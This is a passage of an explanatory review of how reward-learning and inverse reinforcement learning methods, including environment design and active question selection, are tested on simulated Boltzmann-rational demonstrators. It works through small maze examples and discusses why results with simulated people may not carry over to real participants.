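# Simulated Boltzmann demonstrators and real participants in reward-learning experiments

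## What is a simulated Boltzmann demonstrator, and why do researchers use one?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a numerical statement of what someone wants, from that person's behaviour or judgments. Researchers turned to it because few people can write an accurate reward function by hand, and a machine that optimises an inaccurate one may do things nobody wanted. The person can give feedback by demonstrating a task or comparing two attempts at it, among other ways. Learning from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Some methods also choose which question to ask next (active learning) or change the environment in which the person acts (environment design), so that each response reveals more about what the person wants.

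Researchers mostly test reward-learning methods on a computer program that stands in for a person. The program usually chooses actions using a formula called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more probable but still allows worse ones. It is an open question how well results with the program predict results with people, and this depends partly on what the program does.

### A small maze

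Suppose someone is standing at a junction in a maze. A prize worth 1 is one step north, and reaching it ends the walk. The square to the east is an empty corridor that leads only to the same prize, one step later than going north. The square to the west is an exit with nothing in it.

Reinforcement learning describes such a task as a Markov decision process, in which the squares are states and the moves are actions. Transitions determine where each action leads, possibly with some randomness, and the reward function assigns a number to each state (or to each action in a state). A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. In this maze it is 0.5, so a prize one step further away counts for half as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state.

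The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward a walker can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. At the junction, north has a value of 1.0, east has 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and west has 0.

An ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards and looks for a good policy, whereas an IRL learner has the maze and a record of someone's moves and must infer the reward. The record alone never determines the reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, including one that is zero everywhere. The learner therefore needs an assumption about how people's moves depend on their reward.

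### The Boltzmann formula

A Boltzmann-rational person in state s takes action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. The constant β is the rationality coefficient. With the values 1.0, 0.5 and 0 at β = 1, the three exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 5.37 gives the second row below.

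| β | North (value 1.0) | East (value 0.5) | West (value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Only the differences between values matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the table. Multiplying them all by 10 would have the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so a report of "β = 2" is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the rewards. For a related reason, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that nobody can identify a person's β without a known reward to calibrate against. Notation also varies. *Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, divides the values by a constant λ, so a larger λ means more randomness.

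The matching formula for comparisons concerns two trajectories, A and B, each a sequence of states and actions. If R is the total reward along a trajectory, the person prefers A with probability

P(A over B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

A Boltzmann chooser picks the direct route north over the detour through the corridor 62% of the time at β = 1 and 92% of the time at β = 5. Statisticians call this rule for choosing between two options the Bradley-Terry model. Many papers omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. A program that answers comparison questions this way is called a synthetic labeller.

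Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the same expression covers many kinds of feedback once one specifies the options the person was choosing among. A comparison has two options, and for a demonstration they take the options to be every trajectory the person could have produced.

Choosing among whole trajectories can produce different behaviour from choosing action by action. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes share their first stretch. If the person chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the person chooses at each fork, the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. When moves have random outcomes, nobody can pick a whole trajectory in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek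 and colleagues, 2022) uses the action-by-action form for this reason, with a "soft" action value that allows for the person's later choices being noisy as well. Two papers can therefore both report a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 and still generate different behaviour from the same reward.

### Making a demonstration and learning from it

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provide a recent example of the whole procedure.

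1. The researchers fix a true reward. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8×8 grids and drew a reward for every square from a normal distribution.
2. A planning routine computes the action values. The standard one, value iteration, starts from a guess and repeatedly updates each state's value to the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, until the numbers stop changing.
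3. The program draws an action at random in the Boltzmann proportions, moves, and draws again. In the small maze at β = 1 it would walk out of the empty exit in nearly one run out of five. Bajgar and colleagues drew five demonstrations of five steps in each grid, at β = 2, so the learner saw behaviour in at most 25 of the 64 squares.
4. The learner receives the layout and the recorded moves, but not the reward.
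5. The researchers compare what the learner inferred with the reward they fixed at the start.

A synthetic labeller needs no planning. The program adds up the true reward along each trajectory and, in effect, flips a weighted coin.

For the fourth step, most of this work uses Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability that a person with that reward would have made the observed moves, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The Boltzmann formula supplies the middle term:

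P(reward | moves) ∝ P(reward) × Π P(a | s, reward)

where the product runs over all the observed moves.

Suppose the learner is considering two possible rewards for the maze. Under the first, the prize is north, as described. Under the second, the west exit holds a prize worth 1 and the north square holds nothing, so the values of north, east and west are 0, 0 and 1. At β = 1, a person steps north with probability 0.51 under the first reward and 0.21 under the second. Starting from even odds, one step north raises the probability of the first reward to about 0.71, and a step north in a second demonstration raises it to 0.85. If the first demonstration had been a step west, the probability would have fallen to 0.24. If the learner assumes β = 5, a single step north raises the probability to 0.99, and a single step west lowers it to 0.006. The assumed β therefore determines how much weight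 the learner gives each move, including mistakes.

Realistic problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so the learner approximates the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule produces. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced this approach in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), use a random walk through the space of reward functions.

The usual score for the fifth step is regret, the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If the prize is north, regret is 1 when the learner walks west and 0.5 when it takes the corridor. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior has the lowest expected loss. After a single observed step north, that average is 0.71 for the north square and 0.29 for the west exit, so the learner goes north. If the prize is there, it has no regret, even though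 it is still quite uncertain about the reward. Some papers therefore report the error in the learned reward separately, and a method can do better on one measure than on the other.

Bajgar and colleagues rescale returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. In the small maze, a random policy has an expected return of 0.5, so always taking the corridor would score 0 and always going west would score −100. On their grids, the main new method scored 70.8. An older method, AVRIL, scored −22.2, worse than a random policy, when it acted on its average inferred reward.

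### Three kinds of simulated person

Papers use "expert", "oracle" and "simulated human" loosely, and the words can refer to quite different programs.

An optimal oracle always takes the action with the highest value, or always prefers the trajectory with more reward. It is the limit of the Boltzmann formula as β grows without bound. If an oracle goes north every time, a learner can infer that north is best, but not by how much. A Boltzmann chooser sometimes goes east by mistake, and the learner can use the ratio of north to east steps to estimate the gap between their values, because the ratio depends on that gap.

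A Boltzmann chooser makes mistakes only by chance, and mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rarer than those that lose little. Some versions add a second source of noise. For example, the survey describes a labeller who follows the Boltzmann formula in 90% of cases and answers completely at random in the other 10%.

A chooser with a programmed bias errs in a consistent direction. Ghosal and colleagues simulate three such biases. The myopic person discounts the future too heavily, the extremal person attends mainly to the most intense moments of an experience, and the optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. Reversing the sign in the optimist's formula produces a pessimist. For each bias, the program computes distorted values and then applies the Boltzmann formula to them at β = 1. This is probably one reason readers confuse this kind of chooser with the previous one.

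However, the behaviour is not Boltzmann-rational for the true reward. In the maze, the true values of north and east differ by 0.5, as do those of east and west, so the ratio of north to east steps equals the ratio of east to west steps at every β. If the walker's discount factor is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the corridor's value falls to 0.1, and the two ratios become 2.5 and 1.1. No β applied to the true values can produce these unequal ratios.

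Researchers can also vary noise and bias separately. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested an optimal demonstrator and several biased ones, each with and without Boltzmann noise. Learners that assumed an optimal demonstrator did badly when there was noise, and learners that assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator did badly when there was none. Realism is therefore only part of the issue, since a learner can also fail when the person is more consistent than it assumes.

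### Where the formula came from

The formula is older than reward learning. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine how he drew on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to build the multinomial logit model, a practical model of choices among distinct alternatives that has the same exponential form. Ramachandran and Amir brought that form into Bayesian IRL because an expert is more likely to take an action with a higher value and an exponential is easy to work with.

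Ziebart and colleagues derived the same formula from the principle of maximum entropy. They looked for a distribution over paths that matches the features of the demonstrated paths on average, while making as few other assumptions as possible. In that distribution, a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. Jeon and colleagues later derived the formula for a person who settles for a choice that is, on average, within some margin of the best. A wider margin gives a lower β.

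These derivations make the formula a cautious assumption when one knows little else about a person, but they don't show that people choose this way. Ziebart and colleagues had some evidence that people do, from the GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, which covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back for testing, the route their model rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77% for the action-by-action version. The model predicted routes respectably, but nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the result could not show whether the model had recovered them.

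### Why researchers simulate

Researchers use a simulated demonstrator mainly because they know its true reward. They need the true reward to calculate regret and to make finer checks. Bajgar and colleagues, for example, checked whether the learner's 90% intervals contained the true reward of a square 90% of the time. The intervals from their own method did, while those from AVRIL contained it 52% of the time. Neither calculation is possible with a real person whose preferences are private.

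Another reason to use a simulated demonstrator is cost. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the expense of human feedback as the reason for active learning, and the same expense discourages testing it on people. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran each type of experiment on 16 random instances. Fifty queries per instance would require 800 answers for a single method, and each rival method would need its own set. A program supplies these answers almost for free, and fatigue and practice don't affect them.

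Simulation also makes comparisons fair, because researchers can test every method with the same grids, rewards and demonstrator. Any difference in regret then comes from the method or from sampling noise, which more runs will reduce. Researchers can vary β or the strength of a bias while holding everything else constant. They can also prove results about a simulated demonstrator. For example, the 2025 paper gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed for a reliable policy, and the bound grows without limit as β approaches zero.

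In the standard set-up, the learner interprets the demonstrations with the same formula that generated them. The 2025 paper also assumes that the learner knows β, which it describes as usual practice. The learner's model of the demonstrator is then correct by construction. Simulated demonstrators do not have to follow the learner's formula, however. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on a program that had not finished learning its task and on another that planned only a limited number of steps ahead, neither of which sampled from the Boltzmann formula. With real participants, researchers have to establish that the model matches how people behave. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative model of human behaviour, states that if Boltzmann rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, a learner that relies on it cannot infer the correct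 reward from their behaviour.

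## How are environment-design and active-learning methods usually tested?

A simple alternative to environment design and active learning is to put the person in random environments or ask random questions. The gain from either method is how much it improves on that alternative with the same amount of human input. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured this gain for demonstrations.

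These methods address the problem that demonstrations in a single environment can leave most of a reward hidden, no matter how many the learner sees. In a maze with three prizes, for example, a sensible person walks to the nearest one every time, so the learner never finds out about the other two. If the learner can block the way to the nearest prize, the person has to go to another, which reveals it to the learner.

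### Choosing the next environment

The method repeats four steps until its budget of demonstrations runs out.

1. The learner samples reward functions from its current posterior.
2. It searches the available environments for the one in which its best policy, given what it believes so far, has the largest expected regret.
3. The expert demonstrates the task in that environment.
4. The learner updates the posterior using every demonstration so far, each interpreted in the environment where it took place.

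For the second step, let T be an environment, defined by its transitions. Let V\*(R, T) be the highest expected return anyone could get in T if the reward were R, and V(π, R, T) the expected return of policy π. The next environment is

argmax_T min_π E_R [ V\*(R, T) − V(π, R, T) ]

where the expectation runs over the sampled rewards. The difference in brackets is the regret of π if R is the true reward. The inner minimum picks out the policy that is optimal for the average sampled reward. The outer maximum finds the environment where even that policy does badly, so researchers call this a maximin rule.

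The small maze with the junction illustrates the rule. Suppose the learner thinks the prize is equally likely to be north or at the west exit, and it can choose among three layouts. With everything open, the learner has to guess and misses a prize worth 1 half the time, so the expected regret is 0.5. With the west exit walled off, the regret is 0, because the learner can go north and nobody could reach a prize behind the wall anyway. If a wall blocks the direct route north but the corridor stays open, the northern prize is worth only 0.5, so the learner does best to go west, with an expected regret of 0.25. The rule chooses the open maze because it has the highest expected regret.

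Kleine Buening and colleagues prefer regret to a measure of uncertainty alone because regret is unaffected by parts of the reward that would never affect a good policy. They add that choosing environments by regret generally avoids those in which the expert can achieve nothing, since regret there is close to zero. They prove that if the maximin regret reaches zero, the average reward under the posterior produces an optimal policy in every available environment.

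Sampling from a posterior is too slow for large or continuous tasks, so the learner instead uses adversarial IRL, a neural-network method that learns a reward while training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitation. The learner fits one reward to each environment's demonstrations and another to all the demonstrations together. It then chooses the environment in which the joint estimate does worst according to the separate estimates. This is a rough substitute for a posterior, and the computation grows with the square of the number of rounds.

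### Results in mazes and on simulated robots

In the maze test, each of three goal squares has a reward of 1 and each lava square has a reward of −1. The learner can add, move or remove obstacles but cannot move the goals or the lava. It chose three mazes in succession and saw two demonstrations in each. The six demonstrations revealed all three goals and the strips of lava. Demonstrations in one fixed maze revealed only the nearest goal. Random mazes, in which each square had a 30% chance of containing an obstacle, also failed to reveal all the goals, and some had no route to any goal.

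In a second layout, the designed mazes again revealed all three goals but only some of the lava, while random mazes had not revealed all three goals after eight rounds. These results are individual examples shown as pictures, so they do not establish how often the method succeeds. In another test, averaged over five randomly generated 50-state problems and 500 test environments, designed environments beat both random ones and a single fixed one throughout the ten rounds.

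The control tests used a continuous maze and several robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. For each task, the researchers built 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing by adding walls to the maze or changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every method used 50 demonstrations. The designed and random methods split them across 10 environments for the maze and 5 for each robot, while ordinary adversarial IRL used 50 from a single environment. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward and scored it by the true reward, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for the expert. The table gives the average score in the test environments, with its standard error.

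| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Ant | −86 ± 5 | −95 ± 3 | −97 ± 5 |

Average scores were higher with designed environments than with random ones by 18 points in the continuous maze and 16 for Swimmer, but lower by 4 for Hopper and 5 for HalfCheetah. For Ant, a four-legged robot, every version did worse than acting at random. The averages come from five runs in the maze and ten for each robot. If the runs were independent, all five differences between designed and random environments are smaller than two standard errors.

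The case for using several environments looks stronger than the case for choosing them carefully. Random environments beat a single environment by 22 points for Hopper and 24 for HalfCheetah, where design added nothing more. The pattern reverses in the continuous maze, where random environments gained only one point. The choice of environments there was also sensible. One of the 20 was deliberately made useless by preventing the agent from moving, and the design rule avoided it in all five runs.

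### Where the demonstrations came from

Kleine Buening and colleagues used programs to produce the demonstrations in their experiments, as their appendix on experimental details shows, and they report no participants. Yet they write repeatedly of a "human expert" and justify their method by the cost of human input.

In the discrete maze, the expert was a Boltzmann-rational policy that, according to the appendix, "uniformly selected an optimal action" when several were equally good. This wording suggests that the expert always acted optimally, but a noisier Boltzmann policy would also split ties evenly, and the appendix gives no value for β. The learner interpreted the demonstrations using a Boltzmann formula with its own constant, which is also unreported. It is therefore hard to tell whether the learner's model of the expert was exactly right or somewhat too pessimistic.

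In the control tests, the experts were policies trained on the true reward with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each environment had its own expert, with the same settings and amount of training. The experts' mistakes come from imperfect training of a neural network, not from sampling from the Boltzmann formula. The tests therefore use demonstrations that don't simply follow the learner's assumptions, but they provide no information about how people behave when the gravity changes.

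### A successor that chose unsolvable mazes

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose environments by information gain instead of regret. Their method first takes each available environment in turn, then asks for demonstrations wherever they should reveal most about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. They prove that the worst loss across the available environments eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are.

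The proof assumes that the expert follows the Boltzmann formula with soft action values and that the learner knows how noisy the expert is. An appendix extends the guarantee to experts who depart from this model, with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal they are. In the experiments, the expert follows the formula exactly because a program uses it to generate each demonstration.

Villin and colleagues compared their method with the 2024 method on small random problems, using 100 demonstrations and 1,000 new environments. When the available environments differed from one another unevenly, the worst-case loss (multiplied by 100) was 12.6 for their method without its opening phase, 16.5 for the 2024 method and 19.6 for taking environments in turn. When the environments were all about equally different, the loss was 2.9 for this version of their method, 3.3 for the 2024 method and 3.2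 for taking turns. In a test with 100 random mazes, their method needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100.

Many of the mazes it chose had no reachable goal. When every goal is walled off, the simulated expert moves in every direction with equal probability, and the learner infers that all reachable squares have the same reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues had called unsolvable mazes useless and counted avoiding them as a merit of the regret rule. The value of a demonstration in an unsolvable maze depends on what the demonstrator does there, and this experiment assumes that the demonstrator follows the formula. A person might look for a way out, repeat the same few moves or give up, and the learner would treat each of these as evidence about the reward.

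### Choosing questions

Researchers who develop methods for choosing questions test them in much the same way. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask a designer to pick the best of a small set of reward functions, judging each by the behaviour it produces. The method chooses sets that force informative comparisons. For example, if a designer has only compared direct daytime flights with flights that have stops, their answers reveal nothing about overnight flights, so the next question compares a cheap overnight flight with a more expensive daytime one.

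The simulated designer picks a reward function with Boltzmann probabilities based on the true reward of the resulting behaviour. Across 20 questions in a flight-shopping task and a grid task, actively chosen questions led to substantially less regret than random ones. The researchers say they would like to run user studies to find out how accurately real designers answer. They also acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume people answer as well when choosing among many options as among few.

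In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have a designer write a reward function for a simulated car, then show the designer a new traffic scene chosen to be as informative as possible about the true reward. With simulated designers, this produced less regret than showing random scenes or the most crowded ones. They repeated the comparison with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. The experts' true rewards were unknown, so they counted violations such as collisions and driving off the road, and their method again did best. The result is encouraging, although the participants were specialists and violations are a different measure from regret.

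Ellis and colleagues observe that a learner can waste questions on details of the reward that never affect behaviour. Their method lets the researcher specify what the learned reward is for, such as ranking trajectories correctly in a new setting, and chooses questions accordingly. It beat the standard information-gain rule by up to 85%. One of their three tests used real comments from Reddit, but the preferences came from 50 randomly generated reward functions, each a weighted sum of features such as sentiment and readability.

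Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the square where a demonstration should start. The learner simulates demonstrations from each square under many candidate rewards and calculates how much, on average, they would reduce its uncertainty. In two kinds of grid, this gave a more certain posterior and better policies than random starting squares. The researchers simulated the demonstrator using the learner's formula for behaviour and drew each true reward from the learner's prior, so the learner's assumptions about both behaviour and preferences were correct.

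*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) uses more elaborate simulated users. The method is intended for wearable robots such as exoskeletons, where each question requires someone to try a new setting for about two minutes. The learner has to discover how settings affect things like the wearer's effort or speed, and which of those effects the wearer cares about. Park and Collins generated 30 users with different responses and preferences, and added noise to how each setting was carried out, to the measurements and to the users' judgments. In some tests the users also adapted gradually to the device.

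Park and Collins counted the questions needed before the learner predicted users' preferences with 10% error. Random questions took 958, a standard information-gain rule took 563, and their own rule, which looks one step ahead and favours questions that help settle close comparisons, took 413. Their rule would save about 18 hours of trials per person compared with random questions, but 413 questions would still take nearly 14 hours. The total depends heavily on how finely the learner has to discriminate. When the test left out the closest comparisons, about 50 questions were enough. They say they have not yet validated the method in physical trials with people.

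### Who answered, and how noisily

| Paper | Who demonstrated or answered | β of the simulated person | Did the learner know β? | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindermann and colleagues | Boltzmann designer | 0.5 | Yes | None; left to future work |
| He and Dragan | Simulated designer, then people | No value in the main text | Treated as known | 14 robotics experts |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, discrete maze | Boltzmann policy, apparently without mistakes | No value given | Not reported | None |
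| Kleine Buening and colleagues, control tasks | Trained reinforcement-learning policies | Does not apply | Does not apply | None |
| Ellis and colleagues | Boltzmann labeller | Set so that about 95% of answers match the reward | Yes | None |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Boltzmann demonstrator | 1 | Yes | None |
| Villin and colleagues | Boltzmann demonstrator with soft action values | No value in the main text | Yes | None |
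| Park and Collins | 30 simulated users with normally distributed noise | Does not apply | Estimated a noise constant from the answers | None yet |

The values of β in the table are not comparable, because the rewards have different scales. Bajgar and colleagues use β = 1 in a grid where reaching the goal earns 100 points and crossing difficult ground can lose almost as many. If one action is better than another by 10 points, their demonstrator is about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. In their other grid, most rewards are within a few points of each other, so the same β makes the demonstrator much less reliable.

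The value of 0.5 used by Mindermann and colleagues produces less noise than it seems to, because their flights have 20 features, with weights between −9 and 9, and two flights picked at random typically differ by more than 20 points. A designer comparing two such flights would almost never prefer the worse one. Mistakes become common only when the options are nearly equal, although a good selection rule may well select such comparisons.

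The agreement rate that Ellis and colleagues report is easier to interpret. For two options with a fixed gap in reward, 95% agreement means that β times the gap is about 2.9. In the junction maze, where north and east differ by 0.5, this would require a β of about 5.9. Park and Collins provide more information by giving the chance of a wrong answer at several gaps. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, their users choose the worse option 24% of the time when the gap is 0.02, 8% when it is 0.04 and 0.2% when it is 0.08. Running the same comparisons with people would test these figures directly. None of these four papers derived its noise level from measurements of people's choices.

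Most of the learners in the table are given the person's noise level. Park and Collins's learner is not, and it also assumes a slightly different kind of noise from the kind its users have, so their test is somewhat harder than usual. They also tested it on users generated from three further families of functions that it was not built for, which made the test harder still. After 1,000 questions, the learner's error on preferences was between 6.4% and 7.7% for these users, compared with 6.9% for the users it was designed for.

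### What the simulations establish

Simulation is good at exposing faults in a selection rule. Bajgar and colleagues compared their method with an older rule that selects demonstrations starting where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. One of their grids has a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert's choices stay unpredictable however much the learner knows. The older rule selected only demonstrations starting in the jail, so the learner learned nothing about the rest of the grid. Demonstrations from a real person in the jail would be no more informative, so this failure probably does not depend on the simulation.

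Some of the successes also depend little on how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Any demonstrator who heads for the nearest prize won't reveal the others until something blocks the way. The maze test by Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that an algorithm can select what to block automatically, which is an achievement even though the demonstrator was a program.

The size of the gain is harder to carry over to real participants because it varies between simulations. Environment design helped in the continuous maze but not with HalfCheetah. In Park and Collins's tests, the standard information-gain rule beat random questions when users cared about a few outcomes, but it needed more questions than random selection at the largest number of outcomes they tried. Since the ranking of methods changed with the number of outcomes, it could also change with the person answering, though the simulations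 don't show in which direction.

Researchers can test the effects of some wrong assumptions by building them into a simulation. Mindermann and colleagues had the learner assume that the true reward was a weighted sum of features when it also depended on combinations of them. The learner became confident but still had high regret in new environments. Park and Collins found that leaving out something users cared about did far more damage than including something irrelevant. These results are useful warnings for anyone planning a human study, where falling uncertainty would be easy to observe but regret would not. However, such tests cover only the mistakes that researchers think to simulate.

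Seven papers are too few to show how common simulation-only testing is, especially since three come from the University of California, Berkeley, and two others share authors. Other researchers have run user studies of active-learning methods and of goal recognition design, which changes an environment so that an observer can recognize someone's goal sooner.

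## Why might a method that works on a simulated demonstrator fail with a person?

In most of the tests described so far, the learner interpreted behaviour with the same formula that produced it. Researchers who infer hidden causes from measurements, such as a material's properties from how it reflects waves, call this an inverse crime. *The inverse crime* defines the term as using the same, or very nearly the same, theory to generate synthetic data and to interpret them. The people who coined it advised generating the data with a program that has "no connection to the inverse solver".

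Testing a method on a simulated demonstrator can still expose a fault, as it did with the rule that kept choosing the jail square. A successful test is less informative about whether the method will work with people, because the result would be the same however people behave.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence about random events, and scored the learner by the probability it gave to the true reward. When the learner treated a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. For example, one set of tests had 64 candidate rewards, so an even prior would give the true one a probability of 1/64, and a learner that became confident in the wrong reward could give it less than that. A learner that assumed the right type of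 bias did better than one that assumed only noise, even when it had the strength of the bias wrong.

### Mistakes that repeat

A Boltzmann demonstrator draws each action independently, so a mistake today doesn't affect what it does tomorrow. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* gives the example of someone who walks to work by a longer route four days in a row. If the person's reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first, whereas most people would expect the person to take the longer route again.

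The same paper tested this on recordings of real people playing Overcooked, a two-player cooking game. Some players took the same poor action whenever they returned to the same situation. The Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. An alternative model assigns Boltzmann probabilities to whole policies, so it can learn a player's habits during a game. It predicted actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other games.

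Repeated mistakes matter for reward learning because the learner multiplies the probabilities of successive demonstrations. Suppose a learner has to infer whether someone minds walking on gravel. It designs a maze with two routes to the prize. The short route goes through an opening in a wall and across gravel, and the long route is paved. Someone who doesn't mind gravel should take the short route, and someone who dislikes it should take the long one. The simulated person takes the wrong route 5% of the time, and the learner is given this error rate.

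Now suppose that a real person has a 30% chance of missing the opening, and that anyone who misses it takes the long route every time. Someone who doesn't mind gravel misses the opening and gives three demonstrations. Under the learner's model, each one is 19 times as likely to come from someone who dislikes gravel (0.95 against 0.05). If the learner started from even odds, its odds against the true reward are now 19³, or 6,859 to 1. A simulated person who doesn't mind gravel would take the long route all three times in about one test in 8,000 (0.05³), whereas a real one would do so about 30% of the time.

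Giving the learner a more realistic error rate solves only part of the problem. Some people who see the opening will also take the wrong route by chance, so the overall error rate is 33.5%. The table shows the odds against the true reward after consecutive demonstrations of the long route, under three assumptions the learner might make.

| Learner's assumption | After 1 | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
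| Independent errors, 5% of the time | 19 | 6,859 | 6 trillion |
| Independent errors, 33.5% of the time | 2.0 | 7.8 | 950 |
| 30% of people always miss the opening, and the rest err 5% of the time | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A learner with the last assumption gets some evidence from the first demonstration and almost none from the next two. The odds eventually fall because someone who had seen the opening and disliked gravel would have about a 40% chance of mistakenly taking the short route at least once in ten attempts. With either of the other assumptions, more demonstrations make the learner more confident of the wrong answer.

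Spreading the demonstrations over several mazes would help. If a person had an independent 30% chance of missing an opening in each of three mazes, all three demonstrations would go wrong about 3% of the time instead of 30%. Environment design therefore has an advantage over repeated demonstrations in a single maze, provided that people don't make the same kind of mistake in every maze.

People's behaviour can depend on the past in other ways. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn a task from human corrections. This differs from inferring a reward, but research on it also relies on simulated people. A common simulated supervisor takes over when the robot's current action is much worse than the best one available. When eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, the quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether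 or not they took over. They tended instead to step in when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps.

This difference changed which learning method looked best. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six methods by final success rate with four real participants, then with three kinds of simulated supervisor. A method that imitates the corrections did comparatively well with the supervisor that reacts to single bad actions, while another method benefited from a supervisor that took over at random. The third supervisor reacts to stalled progress, and the researchers had fitted it to the earlier participants' data. With it, all six methods ranked in the same order as with the real participants, though that agreement is based on only four people and two tasks. Still, the rankings varied with the simulated supervisor, which is a problem for anyone who has tested a method with only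 one of them.

### A wrong model also chooses the next question

A learner that designs environments uses its model of the person both to choose the maze and to interpret the demonstration. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) makes the same point about experimental design in general.

In the gravel example, suppose the learner's regret would be 0.5 if it were wrong about the person's taste for gravel in a maze that tests it. At odds of 6,859 to 1 that the learner is right, the expected regret in that maze is about 0.00007. Under the regret rule described in the previous section, the learner would choose almost any other maze, so it would be unlikely to discover its mistake. At odds of 3 to 1, the expected regret would be 0.125, and the learner might well test gravel again.

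Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues measured the combined effect in a simulation of choices about risk (*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, 2022). Each question was a choice between a gamble, with one possible gain and one possible loss, and a certainty of no change. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical account that people weight each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed the theory, the learner improved faster with questions it chose than with random ones, though both eventually led to equally good predictions.

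They then generated the answers from cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices of this kind better, while the learner kept its old assumption. Choosing the questions had previously improved the learner's predictions, but now it made them worse than random questions did, averaged over 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each. Larger mismatches generally did more harm, and allowing for more noise in people's answers reduced the harm.

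A narrow selection of points can harm a learner with the wrong model even if the model doesn't mislead it about where to look. If the learner fits a straight line to a curve, random points give a line that does tolerably well everywhere, while points from one part of the curve give a line that fits that part but can be far off elsewhere. In some of the simulations by Sloman and colleagues, the learner's choice of points didn't depend on the answers, and the narrow selection was enough to do damage. With gambles or mazes, the answers affect what the learner asks next, so misreading early answers can narrow the selection further.

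*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows that the choice of data can either amplify or reduce the error from a wrong model, and proposes a selection rule that takes this into account. Barlas and colleagues instead change how the learner treats surprising data. In their example, the learner chooses where to measure to find two hidden signal sources. When some measurements were corrupted, the standard method failed to find both sources. A version that gave less weight to suspect readings, both when choosing locations and when interpreting results, found them. That remedy may be less suited to a person who misses an opening, because a repeated mistake soon stops looking like an outlier.

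### Can a small error in the model cause a large error in the reward?

No model of people will be perfectly accurate, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

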